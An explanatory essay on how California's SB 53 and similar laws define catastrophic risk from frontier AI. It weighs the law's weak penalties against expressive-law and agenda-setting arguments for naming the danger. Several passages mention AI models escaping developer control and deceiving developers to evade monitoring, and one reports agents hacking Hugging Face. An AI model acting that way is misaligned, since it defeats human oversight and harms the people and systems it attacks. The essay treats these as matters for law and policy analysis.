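# Catastrophic-risk language in AI law: what it signals, what it sets in motion and what it may displace

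## What AI statutes say about catastrophic risk

Catastrophic-risk language in AI law is statutory text that names, and usually defines, the danger that an advanced AI system could help cause mass death or enormous financial damage. It entered American law in September 2025 with California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) counts SB 53 as the first bill of its kind to pass. New York and Illinois have since followed.

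The law's definition of catastrophic risk covers an AI model that helps someone release a biological weapon, or escapes its developer's control, and leaves more than 50 people dead or badly hurt. Yet the law mostly requires the companies that build such models to publish documents. These duties resemble product labeling rules more than the nuclear-style licensing system that the definition might lead a reader to expect.

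California's lawmakers chose this combination deliberately. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, and asked a group of researchers and policy experts for a different approach. The group recommended a principle it called "trust but verify". *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a guide to putting SB 53 into practice, explains that officials risk locking in bad rules if they regulate too early and leaving the public exposed to serious harm if they wait. SB 53 requires the companies, which hold much of the technical knowledge, to write down how they manage the risks and disclose their evidence, so that later laws can rest on firmer evidence.

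Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025. The California Governor's Office described it as "commonsense guardrails" in *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025). A California State Assembly committee analysis had called it "very light-touch". The law took effect on January 1, 2026, the date given in the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's summary, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025).

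### The definition, part by part

The act's full text is in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The act imposes duties on two groups of companies. A frontier developer has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. A large frontier developer also had, together with its affiliates, more than $500 million in revenue the year before.

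The definition of catastrophic risk starts with a "foreseeable and material risk". "Foreseeable" and "material" are its only terms for probability, and neither is defined by a number. In ordinary legal use, a foreseeable harm is one that a reasonable person could anticipate, and a material risk is one large enough to matter to a decision. A developer that put the odds of disaster at one in a hundred would have a hard time calling the risk immaterial, but it is unclear from the definition whether a one-in-a-million risk would be material.

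The causation requirement is fairly broad. The developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of the model must "materially contribute" to the harm, but the model does not have to be the only or main cause. The words "storage" and "use" also cover models that the company never released. According to Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, an earlier version of New York's law would have required the harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities, and those activities to be a "substantial factor" in it. A developer whose model helped a terrorist with one stage of a long project could much more easily have argued that its activities did not meet that test.

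To count, the harm must either kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause property damage of over $1 billion. Property includes intangible property, but a fall in a company's share price does not count. An earlier version of the bill set the threshold at more than 100 deaths, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly.

All of this harm must also come from "a single incident", which could exclude large losses made up of many smaller ones. If an unsupervised AI agent ran a thousand separate frauds of $2 million each, the total would be $2 billion, but whether it counted would depend on whether a court treated the frauds as one incident or a thousand.

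Finally, the model must be doing at least one of these things:

- giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out, with no meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The statute requires both the scale of harm and the listed conduct. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, an otherwise useful explainer, lists them as if any one would be enough. If a hospital's AI system recommended the wrong doses one night and 60 patients died, the deaths would meet the casualty threshold, but the statute would not apply because bad medical advice is not on the list. It also would not apply to a cyberattack that a criminal gang runs with a model's help, directing each step, even if the attack does $3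 billion in damage, because the cyberattack clause covers only conduct without meaningful human oversight. The weapons clause has no such condition, so it does cover human terrorists who get a model's help.

The act then excludes some risks from the definition. Information from a model does not count if the public can already get it, in substantially similar form, from a source other than a foundation model (the act's term for a broadly trained, general-purpose model). A company could therefore point to a textbook that contains the same information, but not to a competitor's chatbot that gives the same answer. The act also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, and harm that a model causes in combination with other software if the model did not materially contribute. The main clause already implied this last exclusion.

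SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions of frontier developer and frontier model every year and recommend changes to the Legislature. The review does not cover the definition of catastrophic risk, so the law sets no schedule for reconsidering its thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion.

### Findings, definitions and duties

Findings, definitions and enforceable duties have different legal force, and confusing them can make SB 53 seem stronger or weaker than it is. A legislative finding is an enacted statement of fact or purpose. It imposes no duty, but courts may consult it when a provision is unclear, and SB 53 requires them to read the act liberally "to effectuate its purposes". A definition also imposes no duty by itself, but it sets the reach of every duty that uses the defined term. If the Legislature changed 50 people to 500 in the definition,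 the subject of every framework and incident report would change. An enforceable duty requires someone to act or not to act, and allows an agency or court to respond to a breach.

Most of the strong language in SB 53 is in the findings. Finding (j) records a concern that, unless developers take care, advanced AI systems "could have capabilities that pose catastrophic risks from both malicious uses and malfunctions". This is hedged, since the Legislature found only that there is concern that the systems could have these capabilities. The finding is also wider than the definition, because one of its examples is AI-enabled hacking, which in ordinary English includes the criminal gang described above.

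Finding (n) states that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

In finding (p) of SB 53, the Legislature gives greater transparency as its aim but acknowledges that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care". Due care is a term from negligence law, under which people who fail to take it can be required to pay for the resulting harm. No operative section of SB 53 requires developers to take due care in building or releasing a model.

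The table sorts the main provisions by what they can make a company do.

| Kind of provision | Content in SB 53 | Whom it binds | Result of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Findings (Section 1) | Facts and aims, including the concern about catastrophic risk | No one | None possible |
| Definitions (22757.11) | The companies, models, risks and incidents that the duties cover | No one directly | None directly |
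| Duties to publish (22757.12(a)–(c)) | A frontier AI framework on ten topics; a transparency report with each new frontier model | Framework and risk summaries: large frontier developers. Basic transparency report: all frontier developers | Civil penalty, for large developers only |
| Duties to report to officials (22757.12(d), 22757.13) | Critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent; regular summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use | Incidents: all frontier developers. Summaries: large ones | Civil penalty, for large developers only |
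| Duty to comply with one's own framework (22757.12(a)) | The company must do what its published framework commits it to | Large frontier developers | Civil penalty |
| Ban on misleading statements (22757.12(e)) | No materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or its management; for large developers, none about compliance with the framework either | All frontier developers, with the extra rule for large ones | Civil penalty, for large developers only; reasonable statements in good faith are exempt |
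| Penalties (22757.15) | Up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, through a civil action | Large frontier developers | Only the Attorney General can sue for it |

Several of the act's duties apply to every frontier developer, but its penalties apply only to large ones. For example, a startup with $50 million in revenue that trained a frontier model with investors' money would have to report a critical safety incident, yet the act provides no fine for failing to do so.

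The incident reporting requirement is also narrow. Critical safety incidents include theft of or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and loss of control of a model, but in each case only if death or bodily injury results. They also include harm from a catastrophic risk that has already materialized. The only kind of incident that can arise before anyone is hurt is a model deceiving its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test built to provoke this, in a way that shows materially higher catastrophic risk. Singer and Phillips-Robins call this a high bar and note that earlier drafts set it lower. In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI tools and data. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state said the episode did not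 meet the reporting threshold.

Unlike the provisions in the table, the whistleblower rules that SB 53 adds to the Labor Code let employees go to court without waiting for the Attorney General. The protection is strong but limited to the few employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. If an employee shows that a protected disclosure contributed to the retaliation, the company must prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way without the disclosure. Courts can order temporary relief and award attorney's fees. This part of the act also has its own definition of catastrophic risk, which replaces "frontier model" with "foundation model", so an employee of a frontier developer can also report risks from its smaller models.

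### How toothless is it?

SB 53 sets no state standard of acceptable risk. Each large developer sets its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities and chooses its own safeguards, and no official has to approve either. Gluck finds that neither the California nor the New York law requires any specific test. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required outside audits for some systems, but the Legislature removed that requirement before passage. The act also gives no one the power to stop a release. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) found in November 2026 that California still had no substantive standard that a frontier model must meet before release.

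Read literally, SB 53 would allow a company to conclude that its new model posed a high catastrophic risk, publish a summary of that conclusion, and release the model the same day, as long as the company's framework did not rule this out.

The framework condition still gives the law some force, because a large developer must write, publish, implement and comply with a frontier AI framework. Before 2026, a company that broke its own safety policy mainly risked embarrassment, but now the Attorney General can take it to court.

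How much this binds a company depends on what the company wrote in its framework. If it wrote "We will not release a model that passes our bioweapons threshold until an outside laboratory has tested the safeguards," releasing the model without the test is a violation, and a fairly easy one to prove. If it wrote "We consider the results of relevant evaluations when making release decisions," it is hard to think of anything the company could do that would clearly break that commitment. The law therefore constrains companies most when their promises are most specific, which gives every company's lawyers a reason to prefer the second sentence.

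The statute puts some limits on vagueness. The framework has to describe the developer's approach to ten listed topics, including mitigations, cybersecurity, third-party assessment and the risks of internal use. The Attorney General can seek a penalty for failure to publish a "compliant" document, so a developer that published an empty framework would risk a penalty. It is less clear how little detail a developer could safely give. The Assembly's analysis of the earlier version described the bill as requiring developers to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks, and the word "whether" suggests that "we don't" might have been an acceptable answer to parts of that requirement.

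A company can also weaken its framework, but it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of any material change. The act does not require a good justification, but employees, journalists and competitors can read it, and the ban on misleading statements applies to it.

The one-million-dollar penalty is modest, at less than 0.2 percent of the annual revenue of even the smallest company that could owe it. But the act does not explain how to count violations, so a court might treat a long-running breach as one violation or as many.

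SB 53's duties add to those under other laws, so complying with it does not protect a developer against, say, a negligence suit. In November 2026, California's Attorney General sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack under the state's general Unfair Competition Law. The California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) sets out the allegation that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. SB 53 does override any rule that a city or county adopted after the start of 2025 specifically on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, so a city that found the act too weak could not pass a stronger rule.

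### The question, and three answers

Other governments use similar language. Gluck calls the definition of catastrophic risk in New York's RAISE Act, as amended, identical to California's. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups a law enacted in Illinois with these two as legislation on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The European Union's AI Act uses a related but broader term, "systemic risk", for the most capable general-purpose models.

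In *Governing Frontier AI*, Tran (2025) interprets SB 53 as a compromise that acknowledges catastrophic risk without prescriptive mandates. People disagree about whether the acknowledgment is worth much without them.

Supporters think that a legislature that defines catastrophic risk from AI makes the subject respectable for other officials, gives employees and companies somewhere to report problems, and provides definitions that later, stricter laws can reuse.

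Critics who want stricter laws worry that if a weak law passes first, an enforceable one will not follow. A statute that sounds as if it deals with mass death may satisfy the public and let legislators move on, and companies may accept it to avoid a stronger one.

Other critics object to the message itself, and would object to it even in a law with strong penalties. Some think catastrophic risk from AI is too speculative to belong in a statute. Others think a law about rare disasters draws attention away from harms AI is already causing, such as bias and fraud.

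## The case that naming catastrophic risk does useful work

Supporters of laws like SB 53 rely on the observation that people often change their behavior when a law passes, even if they do not expect to be punished for ignoring it. Legal scholars call this the expressive function of law. In his influential paper *On the Expressive Function of Law*, Sunstein (1996) asked how lawmakers could use legal "statements" to change social norms, the informal rules that people enforce on each other through approval and disapproval.

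Dueling is a standard example, which *Expressive Law and the Americans with Disabilities Act* (Geisinger and Stein, 2016) retells from the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig. A gentleman who declined a duel used to look like a coward. After lawmakers banned dueling, he could honorably decline because he had a duty to obey the law.

SB 53 could give an AI engineer the same kind of cover. Suppose she wants to delay a launch for two weeks to check whether a new model helps people make pathogens. In 2023 she would have had to persuade her colleagues that the danger was real, and some of them would have dismissed it as science fiction. Now she can point out that the law lists help with biological weapons as a catastrophic risk and requires the company to explain how it handles that risk. She can argue for the delay without first convincing her colleagues that a catastrophe is plausible.

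Sunstein argued that lawmakers should not enact a legal statement that has bad consequences, however noble it seems. The case for naming catastrophic risk therefore depends on the effects of naming it, and making that case requires some account of how words in a statute change what people do.

### Two developers and a choice to publish

Richard McAdams, a law professor at the University of Chicago, gave the most precise account in *A Focal Point Theory of Expressive Law* (2000). He argued that a law can work as a focal point, a solution that stands out so much that each person expects the others to choose it. The term comes from the economist Thomas Schelling, who asked people where and when they would meet someone in New York City if they had arranged nothing in advance. More than half chose Grand Central Station, and almost all chose noon. Grand Central is no better a meeting place than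 the Empire State Building, but people expected others to think of it.

A law can coordinate people as the station does. University of Chicago Law School's *Why Do People Obey the Law?* describes a talk in which McAdams gave the example of a one-way street sign. Drivers would have a reason to follow the sign even without police or any respect for the city government, because going the wrong way would take them into oncoming traffic.

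In a hypothetical example of how this could apply to AI companies, two developers must each decide whether to publish their safety assessments. If both publish, each gets a payoff of 4, because customers can compare the two and neither company looks unusually dangerous. A company that publishes alone gets 1, because journalists pick through the problems it admits to while its rival keeps quiet. Withholding is the safe choice, because a company that withholds gets 3 whatever the other does.

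| A company's own choice | Payoff if the other publishes | Payoff if the other withholds |
|---|---|---|
| Publish | 4 | 1 |
| Withhold | 3 | 3 |

If the other company publishes with probability p, publishing is worth 4p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 3p on average, and withholding is worth 3. Publishing is better only if p is above two-thirds. If each company thinks the other is 50% likely to publish, publishing is worth 2.5, so both withhold, even though each would be better off if both published.

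Now a legislature passes a law that requires publication but sets no fine. If the law raises each company's estimate of p from 0.5 to 0.8, publishing is worth 3.4, and both companies publish. The law has this effect only by changing what each company expects of the other, since the payoffs stay the same.

Game theorists call this an assurance game, because each player needs some assurance about the other before taking the risk. The worse the outcome for a company that takes the risk alone, the more assurance it needs. If the payoff from publishing alone were −5 instead of 1, p would have to be above eight-ninths, and a law that raised it to 0.8 would achieve nothing. McAdams made the same point about pilots. They all want to avoid a collision, but a mistake is so dangerous that they might not trust a rule about flight paths that carries no sanctions, and might stay on the ground instead.

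The example fails after one small change. Suppose a company gets 5 if it withholds while the other publishes, because it can study its rival's disclosures and gives nothing away itself. Withholding is now worth 5p + 3(1 − p), or 3 + 2p. Publishing is better only if 1 + 3p is greater than 3 + 2p, which would require p to be greater than 2, and a probability cannot exceed 1. Words alone do not solve this problem, known as the prisoner's dilemma, because each company does better by withholding whatever it expects the other to do. Both end up with 3 when they could have had 4.

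A penalty can make publishing the better choice in this second game, even if it is too small to do so regardless of what the other company does. Suppose a company that withholds expects to lose 1.5 through fines or lost business. Its payoff from withholding is then 3.5 if the other company publishes and 1.5 if it does not. Publishing is better whenever p, the chance that the other company publishes, is above one-half, so expectations matter again, and a law that raises p to 0.8 succeeds. With an expected loss of 1 or less, no value of p would be high enough. If one unit of payoff is worth $10 million, the company would need to expect a loss of more than $10 million. SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation would fall well short of that unless a court counted many violations or customers took their business elsewhere.

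It is not obvious which of these games the real companies are playing. Senator Scott Wiener's July 2025 press release on his bill SB 53, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, gives evidence for both. It notes that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already made voluntary commitments to test their models and set up safety protocols. They would have had little reason to do that if keeping quiet were always the better strategy. But the release also promises that the bill will "establish a level playing field" by turning those commitments into law, and people usually ask for a level playing field when a competitor that ignores the rules is gaining an edge, as in the second game.

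Companies probably differ. A developer that sells mostly to banks and hospitals may gain from publishing as long as its rivals do too, while one racing to catch up may prefer silence whatever its rivals do. McAdams expected this variation and considered it an important reason why expressive law still needs sanctions. He claimed only that a law's words produce some compliance.

Changing one number was enough to reverse the answer, which should also make readers a little suspicious of the method. Posner, in *Richard McAdams' The Expressive Powers of Law*, complains that game-theoretic models of norms "seemed to be able to explain too much". In his view, they are better at showing that cooperation is consistent with rational behavior than at showing that it has to happen.

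### When a legal definition catches on

McAdams developed the theory further in his book *The Expressive Powers of Law* (2015), which gives four conditions for a law to work as a focal point. The situation must involve some coordination, the law must be clear and public enough, and no stronger focal point can be competing with it.

The few companies SB 53 applies to all have lawyers, so publicity is not a problem for the law. Clarity is more of a problem, and Geisinger and Stein's own subject, the Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990, suggests how much it can matter. The Act bans discrimination in employment and in places open to the public, such as shops and clinics. For the employment rules, Congress was vague about who counted as disabled, judges read the definition narrowly, and about 97 percent of the people who sued in federal court lost. For public places, federal regulations specify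 details such as the width of doors and the height of examination tables. Access to public places improved greatly, while unemployment among disabled people kept rising relative to everyone else and reached nearly 80 percent.

This comparison is suggestive, but it does not isolate the effect of clear wording. Geisinger and Stein report that the Justice Department and private lawyers sued often over public places and avoided employment cases, so the clearer rules were also enforced more. Employers may also have held older and deeper assumptions about disability than shopkeepers did.

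SB 53 contains both precise and vague wording. Its casualty threshold of 50 people and damage threshold of $1 billion are precise, like a required door width, so anyone can check or copy them. The duty to describe an approach to mitigating risk is vague, much like the definition of disability. If the theory is right that precise wording helps an idea spread, SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk should spread more easily than any shared idea of good risk management.

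A shared definition can be valuable in itself. Rasmusen (2017), in *Law, Coercion, and Expression*, gives the example of organic lettuce. Farmers and shoppers both gain if "organic" has one meaning, but the word could mean several things, and nobody could tell which meaning others would use until the US government picked one. AI companies were in a similar position before SB 53. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each graded dangerous capabilities on its own scale, so outsiders could not easily tell whether one company's second-highest level was worse than another's.

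Rasmusen also raises an objection, drawn from the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer, that people who want to coordinate can do so without the government. A trade association could have defined "organic", and an industry group could have defined catastrophic risk. Rasmusen answers that a government is big and loud, and people expect others to listen to it. That seems right for AI, where a definition written by the largest developers would have looked self-serving to almost everyone else.

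A focal point can move people only so far. Schelling observed that drivers keep to their side of a painted line even when it is a little off center, but ignore it if it leaves one lane too narrow for a car. Companies would probably also ignore a legal definition of catastrophic risk that had nothing to do with what they already tested for. SB 53 lists weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, which are close to what the companies were already worried about.

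### What people learn from a law

McAdams's other mechanism is information. People revise their beliefs when they learn that a law has passed, then act on the new beliefs. He concentrated on three kinds of information: what other people approve of, how risky an activity is, and how often people break the rule. Geisinger and Stein illustrate them with a law requiring child car seats. A parent might conclude from it that other parents disapprove of driving a child without one, and that doing so is more dangerous than it seemed. If legislators later raise the fine, the parent might conclude that many people have been ignoring the law.

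SB 53 is probably most informative about approval. As Rasmusen points out, a law reveals the views of a group that was strong enough to get it passed, not those of a random sample of citizens. A legislator in another state could learn from SB 53 that a governor whose state is home to many of the leading AI companies, and who had vetoed a stricter bill a year earlier, was willing to sign a law about AI and mass death. His signature would have been less informative if his state had no AI industry to lose.

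The claim that naming a catastrophic risk in law informs people about it is a weaker part of the case, because a law should change someone's view of the risk only if the lawmakers knew something that person did not. OpenAI's biosecurity researchers probably learned nothing about pathogens from the California Legislature. An insurance company, a pension fund or a city official might reasonably take the law as a sign that the risk deserves a closer look, although even they would be learning from the experts the legislators consulted.

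Geisinger and Stein think McAdams left out an important source of information, other people's compliance. Compliance may matter more than the statute's text. When a developer states in a published document that its next model could help a novice build a biological weapon, readers learn of the risk from a company with strong commercial reasons to deny it.

These signals can also backfire. When six day-care centers began fining parents who arrived late, more parents came late. McAdams's explanation is that parents learned from the fine how common lateness already was.

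### From a condition to a problem

A theory from political science about how issues gain attention explains why supporters care so much about getting the phrase "catastrophic risk" into a statute. John Kingdon, in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), distinguished conditions from problems. People put up with a condition, and it becomes a problem when they decide that somebody should do something about it.

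Kingdon described three processes that run more or less separately. Officials notice problems, specialists work on proposals, and the political mood changes. A major new policy becomes possible when the three come together, often after a disaster or an election. Kingdon called this moment a policy window. Windows close quickly, so successful advocates tend to have a proposal ready beforehand. Supporters of SB 53 could argue that it prepares for such a window, because if an AI system helps cause a disaster in 2027, legislators will not have to spend months agreeing on a definition of "frontier developer".

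In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones explained why policy can stay the same for decades and then change very fast. A small group of officials and companies often controls an issue for as long as the public sees it in a favorable light. When that image changes, other institutions start to claim authority over the issue, and their involvement changes the image further. American nuclear power, for example, began as a symbol of progress, and a few specialists managed it. Once critics had made safety the main question, they could take it to courts, regulators and state governments.

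SB 53 brings a new institution into AI safety by requiring developers to report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, which also deals with wildfires and earthquakes. Because officials there work on disasters, they may see a model that escapes its developer's control quite differently from officials who mostly handle consumer complaints.

In a third body of theory, from the Netherlands, the legal theorists Willem Witteveen and Bart van Klink defended some "symbolic legislation", a term usually used as an insult for laws that let politicians look busy. They argued that legislation can work as communication as well as command. The legislature states a value in fairly open terms, which gives people a shared vocabulary, and leaves citizens, companies and officials to work out together what the value requires in particular cases. Van Klink studied Dutch law on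 equal treatment of men and women at work, where a commission hears complaints and gives non-binding opinions.

SB 53 resembles this model in some ways. It names a danger and requires each large developer to explain publicly, in its own words, what it is doing about it. The main difference is that it has no commission, so no California official has the job of reading a company's framework and replying in public that its plan for biological weapons is unconvincing. Journalists and researchers can reply, but a company can ignore them. This type of law depends on a continuing conversation, which may not last long if only the companies are obliged to speak.

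### Respectability, reports and reusable definitions

The claim that SB 53 makes catastrophic risk a respectable issue began with expert evidence. In June 2025 Governor Newsom's working group published its final report, the California Report on Frontier AI Policy. Senator Scott Wiener's press release quotes its findings that evidence of AI's contribution to weapons risks and loss of control had grown even since the draft three months earlier, and that AI companies' own reporting "reveals concerning capability jumps across threat categories". A year earlier, opponents could describe such risks as science fiction, but that is harder to do when the governor's own experts are citing the companies.

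Supporters of New York's RAISE Act made a similar claim. In *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, Andrews quotes Assemblymember Alex Bores as saying that the law "raised the floor for what AI safety legislation can look like". He expected it to lay a foundation for more disclosure, learning and legislation in later years.

Wiener and Bores were promoting laws they had worked on, and Bores's remark is a prediction. Catastrophic-risk language may also be as much a result of the issue's growing legitimacy as a cause of it. Weeks before Wiener's announcement, the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a provision that would have prevented states from regulating AI, so state AI laws were evidently respectable in Washington before SB 53 existed.

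Of the benefits that supporters claim, reporting channels depend least on language alone, because SB 53 creates them by imposing duties and protecting whistleblowers. But the channels need a definition to work. McAdams wrote about the "labeling power" of law, meaning that people can adopt new strategies once the law has named a situation. Without a legal label, an engineer who notices a model deceiving its monitors may have only an odd story to report. If the episode meets the definition of a critical safety incident, the law provides a category for it, an office to receive the report and a 15-day deadline. Others can use the label too. A bank that buys AI services could write a contract that requires notice of any "critical safety incident", without having to invent the term or negotiate what it covers.

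McAdams's example of a smoking ban shows how a label might change behavior inside a company. Police rarely enforce such bans, but nonsmokers become more willing to make a scene, and smokers, expecting one, back down. An employee who thinks the law supports her may similarly be more willing to object in a meeting, and her manager may be quicker to give way. The same label can also discourage her if the incident falls outside it. California concluded that the Hugging Face hack did not meet its reporting threshold, and some employees may have learned from this that a serious incident is not necessarily a matter for the state.

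The reports are also meant to produce evidence for later laws, which is the most developed argument for SB 53. Ziosi and colleagues explain that the "verify" half of "trust but verify" gives government bodies the power to check what the companies claim. They say California should build on SB 53 with stronger outside evaluation, enough information about serious incidents, and preparation for AI that fully automates AI research. One of the writers of their guide, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, also helped lead the governor's working group, so the guide is not an independent verdict on the approach.

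Evidence is useful to a legislature only if it could change what the legislature does. The drafters of SB 53 seem to have understood this, since they openly anticipate more legislation in the finding about smaller developers. But the prospect of more legislation gives developers a reason not to report frankly. Suppose a developer discovers that its model gives a novice real help with a pathogen, and suspects that a frank report would lead to a licensing law costing it $200 million a year. The state is asking this company to supply the best argument for regulating it. SB 53 counters the incentive by banning misleading statements and protecting whistleblowers, but a company can still write an accurate report that draws little attention to the danger. The argument therefore depends heavily on the "verify" half, which seems less developed, judging by Ziosi and colleagues' own list of needed improvements.

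The final effect is anchoring, in which later lawmakers start from an earlier law's definitions. McAdams discussed an experiment of Schelling's in which two people had to divide $16 that one had lost and the other had found. A mediator proposed $11 for the loser and $5 for the finder. Neither had to accept, but both would get nothing if their demands added up to more than $16. Every subject went along with the mediator's split. McAdams thought that legal default rules, which apply unless the parties agree otherwise, work similarly. Each side treats the default as the baseline and expects something in return for giving it up.

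An existing statute could be this sort of baseline for legislators elsewhere. A lobbyist who wants a threshold of 500 deaths, or an advocate who wants 10, has to explain why California's 50 is wrong. Companies also have a reason to support the baseline, because they would rather follow one set of rules than several. Andrews reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic supported the RAISE Act and told *The New York Times* that similar laws in two large states were good for the policy landscape. Most of the players want matching rules, which is the kind of coordination that McAdams's theory requires.

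Ziosi and colleagues expect California's early choices about how to carry out the law to shape its management of AI risk for years. These choices include how much detail to require in a framework and how to sort incident reports.

However, an anchor makes it harder for a later legislature to rise above California's rules as well as to fall below them. In the mediator's experiment, everyone finished at the starting point. Travis Hall of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, told Andrews that the California and New York laws should be "the starting point, not the finish line for legislation".

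### Is naming the danger good in itself?

All of these arguments concern effects. Some legal theorists go further and claim that what a law expresses can make it right or wrong regardless of its effects. If so, naming catastrophic risk might be worthwhile even if no company or legislator behaved differently because of it.

In *Expressive theories of law* (2000), Adler argued that such theories are wrong. He noted that Sunstein had once suggested a society might insist on an antidiscrimination law for expressive reasons without knowing whether it helped anyone, but had later backed away from the idea. Adler started with a simple moral theory, in which only the satisfaction of preferences counts, and added further moral considerations one at a time, including rights and duties. He concluded that the meaning of a law did not become important in itself at any stage. An insulting law can damage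 people's self-respect or social standing, but it is then bad because of the damage, and whether the damage occurs depends on the circumstances.

Koppelman (2001), in *On the Moral Foundations of Legal Expressivism*, replied with a story about King Rex, a racist who stamps the papers of his Black and Jewish subjects and fines them for walking in the park. Everyone else thinks the king is an idiot, and a private fund pays all the fines, so nobody suffers any loss or even distress. Koppelman thinks the king has still wronged these subjects. Drawing on Rousseau and Hegel, he argues that people have a basic need for recognition, and that an insult can be a complete wrong without having any consequences.

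In *Expressive Theories of Law* (2000), Anderson and Pildes objected that Adler had confused expression with communication. A shoplifter's furtive glances express her intention to steal, but she is not trying to communicate it. In their view, an action expresses the reasons behind it. If one man stays away from his sick mother to avoid infecting her and another stays away because he finds hospitals unpleasant, they do the same thing, but only the second expresses a callous attitude. Adler answered that he had criticized only theories about the linguistic meaning of laws, and that he and his critics were largely talking about different things.

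Very little of this dispute affects the practical case for SB 53. McAdams kept his claims about behavior separate from any claim about the moral value of expression, and Adler did not deny that legal statements can have effects. It is also unclear whether Koppelman's argument helps, since a legislature that declines to define catastrophic risk does not call anyone's equal standing into question.

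Anderson and Pildes think a government should express concern for its citizens, but they hold that people express an attitude by acting on the reasons it gives them. A father who never treats his daughter's interests as a reason to do anything, they write, does not actually love her. By that standard, the findings in SB 53 express very little on their own. Any concern the state expresses for the people who might die in a catastrophe is in the duties the law imposes, so a legislature that wanted to express more concern would have to impose greater duties.

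## The case that weak language displaces enforceable duties

Some critics think that solemn language about catastrophe in a law makes the legislature less likely to impose stronger duties, because it satisfies people who would otherwise have demanded them. Their argument holds only if SB 53 does little to prevent the harms it names and a stronger law would have had a real chance of passing without it. If a stronger law had no such chance, SB 53 was at worst ineffective.

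Critics have given more support to the claim that the act is weak. The day after Newsom signed it, the technology journalist Benj Edwards reported that it lacked the "stronger enforcement teeth" of the bill Newsom had vetoed. His article had a blunter headline, *California’s newly signed AI law just gave Big Tech exactly what it wanted* (Edwards, 2025).

Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) rates SB 53 on ten principles for governing AI and gives it no top marks. It rates safety and accountability as "vague" and transparency, the act's own subject, as only "partial". Some of the low marks seem unfair, since a law about catastrophic risk had little reason to cover intellectual property in training data. But the central complaint, that the act provides "merely" a disclosure of intentions, is hard to dismiss. Stanford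 Law School's companion essay, *California’s Disclosure Gambit* (2026), describes how governments responded to nuclear technology with inspections, verification protocols and constant monitoring, none of which SB 53 requires.

The most specific criticism comes from *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. The group points out that a company can find a substantial catastrophic risk in a system already on the market and have no duty under SB 53 to reduce it. Nobody routinely checks whether companies keep their commitments, so enforcement depends on news reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The group quotes Newsom as saying that the bill "does a little, not enough". It still calls SB 53 a good first step, and mainly fears that Congress will copy it.

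### What a million-dollar penalty amounts to

SB 53 caps the penalty for one violation at $1 million, which is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold. The cap does not rise with revenue.

| Annual revenue | $1 million as a share of revenue | Time the company takes to bring in $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| $500 million | 0.2% | 17.5 hours |
| $5 billion | 0.02% | 1 hour 45 minutes |
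| $50 billion | 0.002% | 10.5 minutes |

For a person who earns $60,000 a year, 0.2 percent is $120 and 0.002 percent is $1.20. The maximum penalty for a violation is also only a thousandth of the $1 billion that a property loss must exceed to count as a catastrophe under the act.

Suppose a company has promised in its framework to let an outside laboratory test each new model, and the test would delay a launch by a week and cost $20 million in sales. If the Attorney General has a 50% chance of discovering a skipped test and winning in court, the expected penalty for one violation is $500,000, so the company can expect to save $19.5 million by skipping the test. A court would have to count 40 violations before the expected penalty matched the lost sales.

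A penalty this small means the state contributes very little of the deterrence, although the company may still obey the law because bad publicity and lost customers could cost it far more. Europe's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), allows fines of up to 4 percent of global revenue, which would be $2 billion for the same company. Waldman (2020), in *Privacy Law's False Promise*, thinks a risk of that size does much to make executives take privacy seriously.

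### What makes a law symbolic

People who call a law symbolic may mean that it calms the public, that it honors a group, or that it promises something nobody can deliver. SB 53 is more open to some of these criticisms than to others.

The political scientist Murray Edelman studied how laws calm people. In *Symbols and Political Quiescence* (Edelman, 1960), he distinguished people's interest in resources from their interest in symbols that suggest someone has a threat under control. A customer worried about a gas monopoly may want lower bills, or may want to feel that the government is watching the company. A regulator can satisfy the second want without satisfying the first. Edelman developed this view in his book *The Symbolic Uses of Politics*.

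He returned to the gas company in *The State as a Provider of Symbolic Outputs* (Edelman, 1973). He argued that customers would protest and demand public ownership if private utilities raised their rates whenever they pleased, but that few people complained when a state commission approved the same increases. Yet economists had found that utility laws typically did little to keep rates low.

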